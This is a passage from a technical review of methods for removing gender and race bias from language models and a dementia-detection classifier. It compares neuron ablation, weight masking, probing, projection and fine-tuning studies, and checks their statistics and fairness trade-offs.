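Martra and colleagues also compared the lists for different attributes. In the two Llama models, the top 1% of neurons for any two attributes had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.32, so each list shared between a third and a half of its neurons with the other. They say that an index below 0.33 means at least two thirds of each list is unique to its attribute, but this is a miscalculation, because two equally long lists with an index of 0.33 share half their neurons. Gender overlapped least with the other attributes, though it also produced the weakest signal.

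The researchers measured bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions. In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain enough information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. In the disambiguated ones, the text settles the answer. A positive score means the model favours stereotyped answers, and a negative score means it favours answers that go against the stereotype. The table shows scores on religion questions after they zeroed the top religion neurons.

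| Model | Neurons zeroed | Ambiguous | Disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 5.33% | 3.74% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 5.00% | 4.76% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 3.67% | 4.63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40 | 6.67% | 6.62% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 | 6.00% | 3.84% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 6.67% | 4.00% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 | 1.50% | −1.67% |

In the 3B model, zeroing 20 of 229,376 neurons removed three quarters of the bias on ambiguous questions and reversed it on disambiguated ones. In the 1B model, zeroing five neurons lowered one score and raised the other, while zeroing 40 raised both.

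These scores depend on few answers. BBQ has 600 ambiguous questions about religion, so in the 3B model stereotyped answers outnumbered their opposites by 36 before the edit and by 9 after it. In the 1B model, zeroing 40 neurons widened the gap from 32 to 40. Martra and colleagues did not zero random neurons for comparison, so this increase of eight could be chance, though the drop of 27 in the 3B model is harder to attribute to chance.

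The generated text was just as inconsistent. When the researchers zeroed five race neurons in the 1B model, a police officer in one output wanted to search a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him, but a story about a Latino family moving into a neighbourhood became openly hostile. The researchers chose these examples to show the range of effects, so they don't indicate how common each effect is.

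Neurons chosen for one attribute also affected others. Salamandra's religion score on Spanish questions was originally −9.72%, but it was −14.81% after the researchers zeroed five age neurons and −7.87% after they zeroed twenty.

The 1B model kept an average of 99.49% of its performance on five benchmarks, and Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general abilities run on separable circuits. But they averaged only runs with 5 or 20 neurons zeroed, and did not test general abilities in the runs where bias changed most, which were the 1B model without its top 40 religion neurons and the 3B model without its top 20. Zeroing 20 random neurons out of 131,072 would probably have preserved performance equally well. A model can also lose much of its ability and still keep most of its benchmark score. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 1B model began at 32%, so random guessing (25%)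 would still have kept 78% of its score.

### Why an unsigned score gives erratic results

BiasScore uses absolute differences, so a neuron that pushes towards the stereotype can rank as high as one that pushes away from it. Suppose four neurons contribute +0.4, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.1 to the gap between two groups, for a total of 0.2. Removing them in order of size changes the gap to −0.2, then 0.1, then −0.1 and finally 0. The edit can therefore seem to reverse the bias or only reduce it, depending on where the developer stops.

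Martra and colleagues give this explanation for their own results, which they contrast with an earlier study of BERT by Voria and colleagues. The method in that study selects only neurons that make a stereotyped answer more likely. Voria and colleagues found one to three such neurons per stereotype, and zeroing them consistently made the stereotyped answer less likely. For their own method, Martra and colleagues propose a signed score based on pairs of prompts, where the researcher knows beforehand which prompt in each pair produces the biased response.

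The sign of the activation difference is not enough, because the effect also depends on what the neuron adds to the running vector. For a neuron in the last layer, the contribution to a given answer is roughly

(a_i(p₁) − a_i(p₂)) × (w_i · u),

where u is the direction that raises that answer's score. A neuron that is more active for "Muslim" than for "Christian" makes the stereotyped answer less likely if w_i · u is negative. Gating adds another complication. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out, both of the numbers that a gated neuron multiplies can be positive or negative, and the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. Averaging activations over a whole prompt can cancel some of these differences.

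Even a score with the right sign can lead to overcorrection. In the example, removing both neurons that widen the gap would change the gap from 0.2 to −0.4. The developer would need to remove only the +0.2 neuron or shrink several neurons instead of zeroing them.

### What the top neuron's weak effect suggests

One neuron in the last layer of the 1B model scored 32% higher on religion than any other. Zeroing it alone changed BBQ's overall bias scores by only 0.12 and 0.07 percentage points and left five of nine generated texts unchanged. Martra and colleagues infer that other neurons compensated. They think these neurons are part of a redundant system that regulates how the model expresses bias, and don't store stereotypes themselves.

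If that is right, a developer has to remove every copy of the signal. Removing more neurons makes it more likely that some of them are needed for the task. Redundancy would also make scores unreliable in any method that computes them by removing parameters one at a time, a problem that Zayed and colleagues acknowledge for attention heads.

But the neuron may simply have little effect on the answer. BiasScore measures how strongly a neuron responds to religion, and a neuron can respond strongly while hardly affecting the answer. This neuron does have some effect, since the disambiguated score for religion rose by about one point when it was zeroed. Zeroing pairs of neurons could distinguish the two explanations. If two neurons carry the same signal, zeroing both should have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of zeroing each alone.

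Martra and colleagues also base the idea of regulation on the ambiguous and disambiguated scores moving in opposite directions in six of eight runs on the 1B model. This is weak support, because two unrelated scores would move in opposite directions in at least six of eight runs about 14% of the time.

### Gender and impairment in audio-language models

The test closest to the dementia classifier comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*. They gave picture descriptions from the Pittsburgh corpus to eight models that accept both speech and text, and asked each model whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. They did not fine-tune the models for the task.

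Five models were accurate enough for the main analysis. In each, the researchers measured how often every neuron's gate was positive for healthy speakers and for impaired ones, and selected the 0.5% of neurons with the largest difference. For example, a neuron whose gate was positive for 60% of tokens from healthy speakers and 45% from impaired speakers scored 0.15 and went into the "healthy" mask.

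They compared the effect of zeroing each mask with that of zeroing 20 random masks of the same size and the same distribution across layers. Seven of the 24 masks moved decisions in the expected direction significantly more than random masks did. In Kimi-Audio, zeroing one "healthy" mask made the model misclassify as impaired 88% of the healthy speakers it had previously classified correctly, compared with 16% for random masks.

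The researchers then built gender masks in the same way, by asking whether the speaker was male or female. They tested whether each kind of mask affected the other decision.

| Intervention | Effect on the other decision |
|---|---|
| Zero the impairment neurons | Gender log-odds stayed within the random range for 5 of 7 masks, and gender decisions stayed the same for 6 |
| Zero the gender neurons | Impairment log-odds stayed within the random range for 9 of 12 masks |
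| Push the gender neurons towards the average for one gender | Impairment log-odds stayed within the random range in 27 of 30 tests |

The 27 out of 30 result is weaker evidence than it looks that the model uses separate neurons for gender and impairment, because the test was not very sensitive. Even pushing the impairment neurons in the same way did not affect impairment decisions significantly more than pushing random neurons, after correction for the number of tests. It is therefore unsurprising that the gender neurons rarely had a significantly larger effect than random ones.

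Zeroing is the better test, and under it a quarter of the gender masks did affect impairment decisions. The gender and impairment masks had few neurons in common, so Zhao and colleagues suspect that the two signals interact at a later stage. If so, a gender mask can avoid every neuron in the impairment mask and still affect impairment decisions.

These mostly separate neurons conflict with the shared weights in BERT only if both studies measured the same thing, and the Jaccard index in the BERT study shows only where training changed the weights. Sheng and colleagues also zeroed the shared weights and the gender-only weights separately, using the intersection and difference masks, and saw similar trends from both, but they had no random masks for comparison. Zhao and colleagues did, but their models were unlikely to link gender with impairment, because gender was almost unrelated to diagnosis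 in their recordings and the models had not trained on those labels. The audio models show that gender and impairment can use largely different neurons, which is encouraging for ablation, but fine-tuning at α = 3 encourages a classifier to link them, so it may use the same neurons for both. Running the same matched-mask test on BERT after training at α = 1 and at α = 3 would show whether it does.

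Zhao and colleagues also found that a few neurons can control a decision even when the information behind it is spread widely. A linear classifier trained on the activations of the impairment neurons detected impairment with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97, and one trained on the same number of random neurons did about as well. The selected neurons had an advantage of 0.118 when the classifier used only eight, but this mostly disappeared when it used a few hundred. If gender is spread in the same way, ablation could stop a model from acting on gender but leave enough information for a probe to detect it.

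Neurons may also control a decision without processing the evidence for it. For the four strongest masks, adding one constant to every speaker's log-odds accounted for 61% to 91% of the change. The model became more likely or less likely to answer "impaired" overall, but its ranking of speakers stayed much the same. Such a shift could explain part of Dual Filter's success on ΔFPR, as could a general loss of confidence.

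Opposing neurons were a problem here too, even though the score records which class each neuron favours. One Kimi-Audio mask raised the average probability of impairment by 0.27, but a mask twice the size that included all the same neurons raised it by only 0.06. The added neurons must have offset most of the effect, so the effect of removing a neuron can't be reliably predicted from when it is active.

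### Whether a single neuron has one main job

Researchers also disagree about whether neurons are the right units to remove. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the standard view that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. If so, zeroing a "gender neuron" would also disrupt its other functions.

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) disputes this. It treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the figures depend on what counts as one job. A technical companion from the same company, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), calls neurons sparse, predictable and easy to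 describe concisely.

Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that the most active neurons explain most of a model's computation and are about as easy to interpret as features learned by a second network.

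*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) gives evidence that one neuron can serve different concepts at different activation strengths. It reports that intervening only within a certain range of a neuron's activation does substantially less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron.

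Even if Cammarata is right, ablation could still fail. A neuron with one clear job may help predict both gender and dementia. Suppose a neuron detects hesitation, and in the training data both men and people with dementia hesitate more. Zeroing it would remove a clinical sign along with the gender cue. A signal can also be spread over many neurons that each have a clear job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

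This work mainly concerns general language models, not classifiers fine-tuned for a task such as diagnosis. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) does compare fine-tuned models with their original versions, but the fine-tuning had given them hidden behaviours such as backdoors. It concludes that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pre-training. If the same is true of a dementia classifier, Dual Filter may miss some of the neurons through which the classifier uses gender, because the method looks for large changes.

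## Whether the removal lasts and carries over

Sheng and colleagues measured Dual Filter's effect on the classifier's outputs immediately after masking. They report AUPRC, ΔFPR and ΔSP but no probe results, so the masked classifier may still have gender information in its internal vectors. They also don't report applying a mask from one corpus to the other, or training a masked classifier on new transcripts.

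### Erasing an attribute and no longer using it

Gender has been erased from a model if no probe can predict it from the internal vectors. If the information is still there but doesn't affect the decision, the model has only stopped using it. In the earlier two-number example, zeroing the head's weight on the gender number only stops the model from using gender. Erasing gender would mean zeroing the weights that produce that number.

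Disuse is less safe than erasure if the classifier will change, because another round of training can pick the signal up again.

Sometimes disuse is the goal. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, wanted the chat model Gemma-2-9B to stop linking occupations with race but still recognise which racial group a name is associated with. They asked it to assign a race to names and to occupations, and measured bias in the occupations as

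KL = Σ P(c) log( P(c) / R(c) ),

where P(c) is the share of occupations the model assigns to group c and R(c) is an equal share. The result is zero if every group gets the same share. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found the 100 features in each layer that most influenced the answers about names, and set them to zero. Bias in the occupations fell by 34.2%, while accuracy on names, originally 94.9%, fell by only 2.1%. The model must still have contained information about race, since it could still classify the names.

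The outcome depended heavily on the method used to choose features. Zeroing features that correlated with race in the occupation prompts lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and hardly reduced bias. Zeroing only the features that both selection methods picked could raise bias by more than 95%. Even the best edit lowered the bias score by 1.27 for engineers but raised it by 0.36 for janitors. *GKnow* (2026) zeroed only the neurons that ranked highly for gender stereotypes and not for other gender questions, but this edit was too weak to change the models' final predictions.

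A probe can also fail while the model's behaviour barely changes. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) trained a probe to distinguish stereotyped sentences from anti-stereotyped ones using the attention outputs of Llama 3.2 1B. Zeroing about 5% of the neurons, chosen for their importance to the probe, reduced its accuracy from 80% to chance. But the model still preferred the stereotyped sentence on 57.7% of test items, down from 58.2%.

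D'Souza seems to have used the same probe throughout, so a newly trained one might have found the signal in other neurons, and the model could have used those neurons too. In GPT-2, a classifier given only the token embeddings was 73% accurate, so later layers could get the signal without the zeroed neurons.

### New probes on masked models

A fairer test trains a new probe after the masking, as Zhang, van de Meent and Wallace (2021) did in *Disentangling Representations of Text by Masking Transformers*. They learned masks for the last six blocks of a pre-trained BERT without changing its weights. One task was to detect toxic tweets, and in its training data 85% of tweets by Black authors and 15% of those by white authors were toxic (α ≈ 5.7). The other was to detect positive film reviews, with the film's genre as the attribute to hide. They trained and tested the probes on data without these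 correlations.

| Version of BERT | Toxicity accuracy | Race probe | Genre probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained, new head only | 68.2% | 76.8% | 81.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 70.4% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial training | 70.2% | 67.0% | 80.3% |
| Masked weights | 70.4% | 59.8% | 72.0% |
| Masked activations | 71.4% | 63.5% | 79.0% |

Zeroing weights with a mask removed more information about the attribute than adversarial training did, without reducing accuracy on toxicity. Masking can therefore remove much of this information, though a probe still predicted the attribute more accurately than chance (50%).

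This doesn't mean that Dual Filter removes as much, because Zhang and colleagues trained their masks specifically to separate race from toxicity. They used sets of three tweets. If the first was a toxic tweet by a Black author, the second was toxic but by a white author, and the third was harmless but by a Black author. They trained the toxicity mask to place the first two close together and the third further away. Toxic tweets by white authors and harmless tweets by Black authors are rare in the training data, so adding them also rebalances the data. The adversarial baseline was apparently trained without this rebalancing, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

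The same test would be easy to run on Dual Filter. It would involve freezing the masked classifier, training several new probes on healthy speakers, and comparing their accuracy with that of probes trained after random masking. But the Pittsburgh corpus has only 98 healthy speakers, so a small amount of leakage would be hard to detect.

Researchers have tested the other methods more in this way. New probes often recovered the attribute after adversarial training or linear erasure, and to some extent with ModDiffy's modules in place. On biographies, new probes performed close to chance after Obliviator or the conditional autoencoder.

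### How easily a probe can read gender

Probe accuracy doesn't show how much training the probe needed. Description-length probing accounts for this by measuring how many bits it takes to send the gender labels to someone who already has the model's vectors.

1. Send the first block of labels without a probe. With two genders, each label costs one bit.
2. Train a probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe to encode the next block. A label to which it gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing.
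4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until all the labels have been sent.

Compression is the number of bits needed to encode the labels without a probe divided by the number needed with one. If 1,000 labels take 1,000 bits without a probe and 50 with one, compression is 20. Higher compression means gender is easier to predict from the vectors.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) applied this test to BERT and RoBERTa, using biographies. (The paper's written definition inverts the ratio, but its results make sense only with the ratio as used here.) In the last layer of BERT-large, compression was 23.08. Swapping gendered words in the training text throughout pre-training reduced it to 11.98, while doing so only after pre-training reduced it to 20.34.

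Even 11.98 is high. It means about 0.083 bits per label, equivalent to a probe that always gives the correct gender a probability of about 94%. So the most effective method tested made gender harder to detect but did not come close to erasing it.

Output tests made debiasing look more effective than tests of the encoded gender information did. In BERT-base, debiasing adapters lowered the preference for stereotyped sentences from 58.0% to 54.2%, and a projection method lowered it to 53.4%, where 50% is neutral. But Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that the adapters had mixed effects on the encoded gender information and that the projection did not remove it effectively. Extra dropout, which randomly switches off more of the network during training, slightly improved the output scores but raised compression from 23.47 to 24.63. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar did not test weight masking or the newer erasure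 methods.

### From one kind of advice to another

Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, tested whether a mask chosen in one context works in another. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model, for advice about named people. In the main scenario, the user wants to buy something from the person, such as a car or a bicycle, and asks how much to offer. They used 64 names that people strongly associate with Black or white Americans, such as Jamal Washington and Hunter Becker. They ran each prompt 100 times and kept the ten products, out of 30, with the largest racial gaps in the suggested offers.

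They measured the gap as a standardised mean difference,

SMD = (average for Black names − average for white names) / s,

where s is the pooled standard deviation of the answers. Before pruning, the average was −0.59. If the offers for a bicycle had a standard deviation of $100, the model would suggest offering a seller with a Black-associated name $59 less.

To choose neurons, they multiplied each neuron's activation by its weights and added up the results over the prompt. They ranked the neurons separately for Black and white names, selected the top 40% for Black names, excluded any that were also in the top 35% for white names, and set the remaining selected neurons to zero. They scored each attention head by its largest attention weight from any later token to the name, then selected the top 40 heads for Black names and excluded any in the top five for white names.

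They then compared three ways of choosing what to prune. The first used the same prompt for selection and testing. The second pruned only the components selected for all nine other products. The third pruned only those selected for all nine prompts about services, leisure activities and personal finance, such as how much of their income someone should save for childcare. All the tests used the purchase prompts.

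| Prompts used to choose the components | SMD after pruning neurons | SMD after pruning heads |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| Similar prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Other contexts | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Ablating neurons chosen on the same prompt removed the gap and slightly reversed it. Ablating neurons chosen in other contexts removed only 37% of it, and ablating attention heads chosen in other contexts removed about 3%. Between 12% and 16% of the neurons selected on a prompt from another context were also selected for a given product, with the most overlap for services and the least for leisure activities. Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias partly as a general concept and partly in ways specific to each context.

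At least 98% of answers were still numbers within the original model's normal range. This check is narrow, because a model that suggested the same ordinary price for everything would pass it.

The size of the masks may explain some of the decline. A neuron has to appear on nine lists to enter the second or third mask, and lists from different contexts overlap less, so the third mask is the smallest and, as Ma and colleagues note, changes the model least. Pruning the same number of neurons with each mask would show how much of the decline comes from the change of context.

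The selection rule also selects neurons that may have nothing to do with race. If a neuron ranked 37% of the way down both lists, the rule would remove it, even though it matters equally for both groups. If the two rankings were identical, the rule would still remove 5% of the neurons and 35 heads. Two unrelated masks that each covered 5% of the neurons would overlap by 5% by chance, so an overlap of 12% to 16% could be two or three times the chance level. But the masks may cover more than 5%, and Ma and colleagues report no random masks for comparison.

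Vector editing carried over better in one set of hiring tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* found race and gender directions using a simple synthetic dataset, then applied them to realistic hiring prompts. The edit reduced differences in interview rates to below 2.5% in every case and usually below 1%. All the tests concerned hiring, so they resemble Ma and colleagues' transfer between products more than their transfer from finance to prices.

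An edit for one attribute can also affect others. When Shan and Mueller zeroed features linked to assumptions about the education an occupation requires, one method of selecting the features reduced education bias by about 31% but increased race bias by 3%. The other method reduced gender and race bias by more than 9% each but increased education bias by 75.5%, because the model began answering "Bachelor's degree" for most occupations.

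The main experiments on adversarial training and on modules did not include a comparable test. Hauzenberger and colleagues, for example, trained and tested each module on the same collection of texts. For Dual Filter, a first step would be to find the gender weights using the Pittsburgh picture descriptions and zero them in a classifier trained on the Carolinas interviews.

### Who should be responsible for the bias

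Ma and colleagues argue from their results that legal responsibility should fall at least partly on deployers, the companies that put a general model to a specific use, because a developer can't foresee every use, while a deployer knows the setting and often has the data needed to test for bias there. They think this supports the EU AI Act's focus on specific high-risk uses. They also discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, a US case in which the court accepted that a provider of résumé-screening software could be liable for discrimination, as employers are. They think holding the developer of the underlying language model liable would be less effective, unless the developer could get data from the deployer.

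This argument assumes that developers have no general remedy. The experiments show only that one way of choosing components carries over poorly, in one model and for one kind of racial bias. If edits like the one in the hiring tests work across many more uses, developers could do much of the work themselves.

The argument also depends on deployers being able to fix the problem. A company that uses a model through an online service usually can't zero the model's neurons or edit its vectors. It could test for bias and reject a biased model, but it would need the developer to fix it. Even if every use needs its own mask, the law could require developers to provide the access and tools for making one.

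### How further training brings bias back

If a classifier that has stopped using gender is fine-tuned again on data in which gender correlates with dementia, it can lower its error by using gender again. The possible reduction in error is large at α = 3 and mostly absent at α = 1.

In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) debiased BERT-base by training it on text with balanced gendered words, then fine-tuned it on ordinary tasks. The debiased model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 53.2% of test items before fine-tuning and in 54.5% to 54.9% afterwards, depending on the task. Fine-tuning on fewer examples brought back less bias. They found that in most practical cases, the debiased model's score was roughly the lowest a fine-tuned version could reach.

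They attribute the relearning to forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned before. The attention heads that contributed most to gender bias were not the same before debiasing, after debiasing and after fine-tuning. Their remedy, ProSocialTuning, penalises movement in the heads that debiasing had improved:

loss = task loss + γ Σ_h s_h ‖θ_h − θ_h,debiased‖²,

where θ_h holds the weights of head h, s_h reflects its importance for the task, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This kept the score at 53.6% after training on sentence similarity and 54.0% after training on logical inference. After occupation prediction it was still 54.7%, but the bias in the occupation predictions themselves fell from 0.013 to 0.003. With three runs per setting, the smaller differences may be noise.

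Liu and colleagues debiased their models before fine-tuning, whereas Dual Filter masks the classifier after fine-tuning, so their finding matters for Dual Filter mainly when a clinic later updates its classifier.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make an attribute easier to read. When Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned their models to predict occupations, gender became harder to read, with compression falling sharply, especially in the last layers. They suggest much of the remaining bias may be in the classification head. They did not test this by changing the head, and when Sheng and colleagues masked only the head, the bias remained. In contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised the race probe's accuracy from 76.8% to 93.0%. The strong correlation between race and toxicity in their training data probably explains much of the difference.

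Zeroing parameters offers limited protection against relearning. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT to find names of people, places and organisations, then zeroed the half of its neurons most strongly associated with place names. The model's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but recovered to 0.915 after two epochs of retraining. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers, often in neurons that had already responded to similar concepts.

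This is a harsher test than retraining a dementia classifier would be, because Lo and colleagues retrained the model on a task that requires it to recognise place names. Retraining on dementia labels would encourage the model to relearn gender only to the extent that gender helped predict those labels.

How easily zeroed weights recover depends on which ones are zero. The gradient for a neuron's outgoing weights is proportional to its activation, and the gradient for its incoming weights depends on the outgoing ones. If the incoming weights, outgoing weights and any bias term are all zero, both gradients are zero and the neuron stays inactive. Dual Filter zeroes scattered single weights, which ordinary training can change again. A developer can prevent this by holding those weights at zero, but the other weights could still learn the shortcut.

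The other methods have related weaknesses. After adversarial training, the encoder can relearn gender unless the developer keeps the adversary, which requires gender labels for new data. A frozen module does not adapt when the weights around it change. When Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned BERT around frozen modules, the best one narrowed the gap in true positive rates by only about one point.

A projection can become out of date when the encoder changes. Suppose it removes the direction (0.8, 0.6), and further training moves the difference between women and men to (0.6, 0.8). The old projection would then leave 28% of that difference in place. Refitting takes little compute, but the developer has to do it after each change.

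## What each method costs in task accuracy

Removing gender information from a dementia classifier is likely to make it somewhat worse at detecting dementia. Part of that loss depends on the method, because a mask or a projection can remove clinical signs along with gendered wording. Another part depends only on the data and on how the developer defines fairness, so no method can avoid it.

### The unavoidable part

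Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier flags the same share of women and men as having dementia, its error rates for the two groups add up to at least the difference between their true rates of dementia.

1. False positives raise the flagged share above the true rate, and missed cases lower it, so p − b equals the false positives minus the missed cases, both as shares of the group. The group's error rate is their sum, so it is at least |p − b|.
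2. Since b_w − b_m = (b_w − p) + (p − b_m), the difference |b_w − b_m| is at most |b_w − p| + |p − b_m|.
3. By step 1, each term on the right is no larger than that group's error rate. Therefore

Err_w + Err_m ≥ |b_w − b_m|.

At α = 3, 180 of 240 women and 60 of 240 men have dementia. A classifier that flags 120 people in each group misses at least 60 women with dementia and wrongly flags at least 60 healthy men. Each group's error rate is therefore at least 25%, and the two rates sum to at least 50 points, the difference between the groups' dementia rates of 75% and 25%. Flagging 180 people in each group could move all 120 errors to the men but wouldn't reduce the total. A classifier that flags equal numbers of women and men therefore can't exceed 75% overall accuracy, which is the accuracy of predicting dementia for every woman and no man.

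At α = 1, the true rates are equal and the bound is zero. In the Pittsburgh corpus as collected, the bound is only about 7 points.

The bound is weaker if the classifier may still flag the groups at somewhat different rates:

Err_w + Err_m ≥ |b_w − b_m| − ΔSP.

Reducing ΔSP to 0.2 at α = 3 would still force the error rates to add up to at least 30 points.

Zhao and Gordon prove a similar bound for leakage, with ΔSP replaced by d, the total variation distance between women's and men's internal vectors. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of (1 + d)/2. A perfect dementia classifier at α = 3 requires d to be at least 0.5, so some probe can predict gender from its vectors with at least 75% balanced accuracy. If leakage is at chance, accuracy on dementia can't exceed 75%. This holds for probes tested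 on the skewed population, but if the test data has gender balanced within each diagnosis, leakage can be at chance without any loss of accuracy.

Neither bound applies to ΔFPR or to robustness. A classifier that makes no mistakes has a ΔFPR of zero at every α. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a perfect classifier also has equal error rates across groups, however much the true rates differ. A low ΔFPR, which Dual Filter targets, therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, and neither does a low ΔSP on the balanced test set that Sheng and colleagues used.

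In practice, a method can lose much more accuracy than the bound requires, or lose some where the bound requires no loss. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, as 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women did. They then added an adversary trained to predict gender. The last column shows the bound, calculated from these rates and ΔSP.

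| Weight of the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | ΔSP | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points | 16.5 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points | 16.9 points |

They take these results as confirmation of the theory, but the test is weak because the errors were far above the bound throughout. Equal positive-prediction rates would require the groups' error rates to sum to at least 19.7 points, and the ordinary network's already summed to 27.5. With a weight of 5, the adversary removed most of the difference in positive-prediction rates (ΔSP) and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and hardly changed ΔSP, so most of that loss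 was probably due to bad tuning.

The bound matters more for a classifier trained and used at α = 3. If its error rate were 20% in each group, the two error rates would sum to 40 points, and equalising the groups' prediction rates would have to increase that sum.

### Accuracy before and after a shift

Removing a shortcut usually lowers accuracy on data like the training set, because the shortcut works there. Suppose clinical signs alone give the right diagnosis for 70% of people, whatever their gender or diagnosis. At α = 3, the gender rule is right 75% of the time, so switching from it to clinical signs loses 5 percentage points. At α = 1/3, the rule is right only 25% of the time, so switching gains 45 points. The two are equally accurate at an α of about 2.3, where 70% of the women and 30% of the men have dementia.

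Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, prove a general version of this. They assume that a model's error rate within each group stays fixed while the sizes of the groups change. Imagine an ordinary model with an error rate of 10% in the majority group and 30% in the minority group, and a second model, trained to have equal error rates, with 18% in both. If the majority makes up 80% of the new population, the ordinary model has an overall error of 14% and the fair one is worse. If the majority makes up 40%, the ordinary model's error is 22% and the fair one is better. The two models tie when the majority's share is

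(30 − 18) / (30 − 10) = 60%.

In the dementia data, the share of women stays at half but the diagnoses shift, so the relevant groups are the four combinations of gender and diagnosis. Maity and colleagues extend their analysis to such groups and find that fairness training doesn't always help. They construct a case where it makes the model worse on the new population, even though the best possible classifier for that population is fair.

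A test on reversed data can also reward overcorrection. If a classifier that detects dementia perfectly is forced to flag half the women and half the men at α = 3, it must miss a third of the women with dementia and flag a third of the healthy men, so its accuracy falls to 75%. At α = 1/3 both groups are smaller, so the same error rates give 92% accuracy. The classifier looks robust, yet it treats being male as a sign of dementia. ΔFPR would reveal this because the classifier flags a third of healthy men and no healthy women, so accuracy after a shift is best read together with ΔFPR.

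### Weight masks against ConGater and ModDiffy

In the only direct comparison of their filters with removable modules, Sheng and colleagues trained every method at α = 3, tested it at α = 1/3, and plotted AUPRC against ΔFPR. Each point is one setting of one method, and the best points are in the upper left, where AUPRC is high and ΔFPR is small. If one method reaches an AUPRC of 0.78 at a ΔFPR of 0.10 and another reaches 0.74 at the same ΔFPR, the first has the better trade-off. If the first has a higher AUPRC but also a larger ΔFPR, the choice depends on how much the developer cares about each measure.

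ECF and Dual Filter did better than ConGater, ModDiffy and the original Confounder Filter on both datasets. ECF did best on the Carolinas interviews and Dual Filter's difference mask on the Pittsburgh descriptions. Sheng and colleagues plot these results without giving the underlying numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

There are several reasons to think the comparison favoured the masks.

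Sheng and colleagues tested fewer settings for the modules than for Dual Filter. They ran ConGater at five strengths (ω from 0.2 to 1.0) and ModDiffy at five mask cutoffs (0.1 to 0.9), and otherwise kept the default settings for both. They tested Dual Filter at 61 values of k for each of its three masks. Neighbouring values of k give almost the same mask, so these amount to far fewer than 61 independent attempts, but the extra attempts still make a lucky result more likely for Dual Filter. Sheng and colleagues also count the finer trade-off curve as an advantage of masking. It is an advantage over ModDiffy, but users can set ConGater's ω to any value between 0 and 1 without retraining.

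ModDiffy's settings may also have been poorly chosen. If the cutoffs are shares of the model's weights, even the smallest is ten times the 1% limit that Hauzenberger and colleagues used for BERT-base. Varying the cutoff changes how many weights a module may alter, which controls rather indirectly how strongly the module removes gender. The weight on the adversary's loss controls that more directly, but Sheng and colleagues don't list it among the settings they varied.

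The training data may have mattered more than either. For biographies and hate speech, Hauzenberger and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller group until the attribute was balanced within each task label. Sheng and colleagues, who trained the modules at α = 3, don't mention balancing the data for them, so the modules may have learned to hide signs of dementia along with gender. The two filters avoided this problem because they learned gender from healthy speakers only. A fairer test would train the modules' adversaries on healthy speakers too.

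ΔFPR was also a noisy measure. A 150-example test set at α = 1/3 has about 19 healthy men. If their predicted probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, the men's average alone has a standard error of about 0.07. Masking may also have lowered ΔFPR simply by making the model less confident, whereas the modules train on a task loss that rewards confident correct predictions.

This does not show that the modules would have done better. With 480 training examples, many of them duplicates, an adversary has little to learn from, so a method that doesn't need one may be the better choice.

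### Adversaries, modules and projection on the same texts

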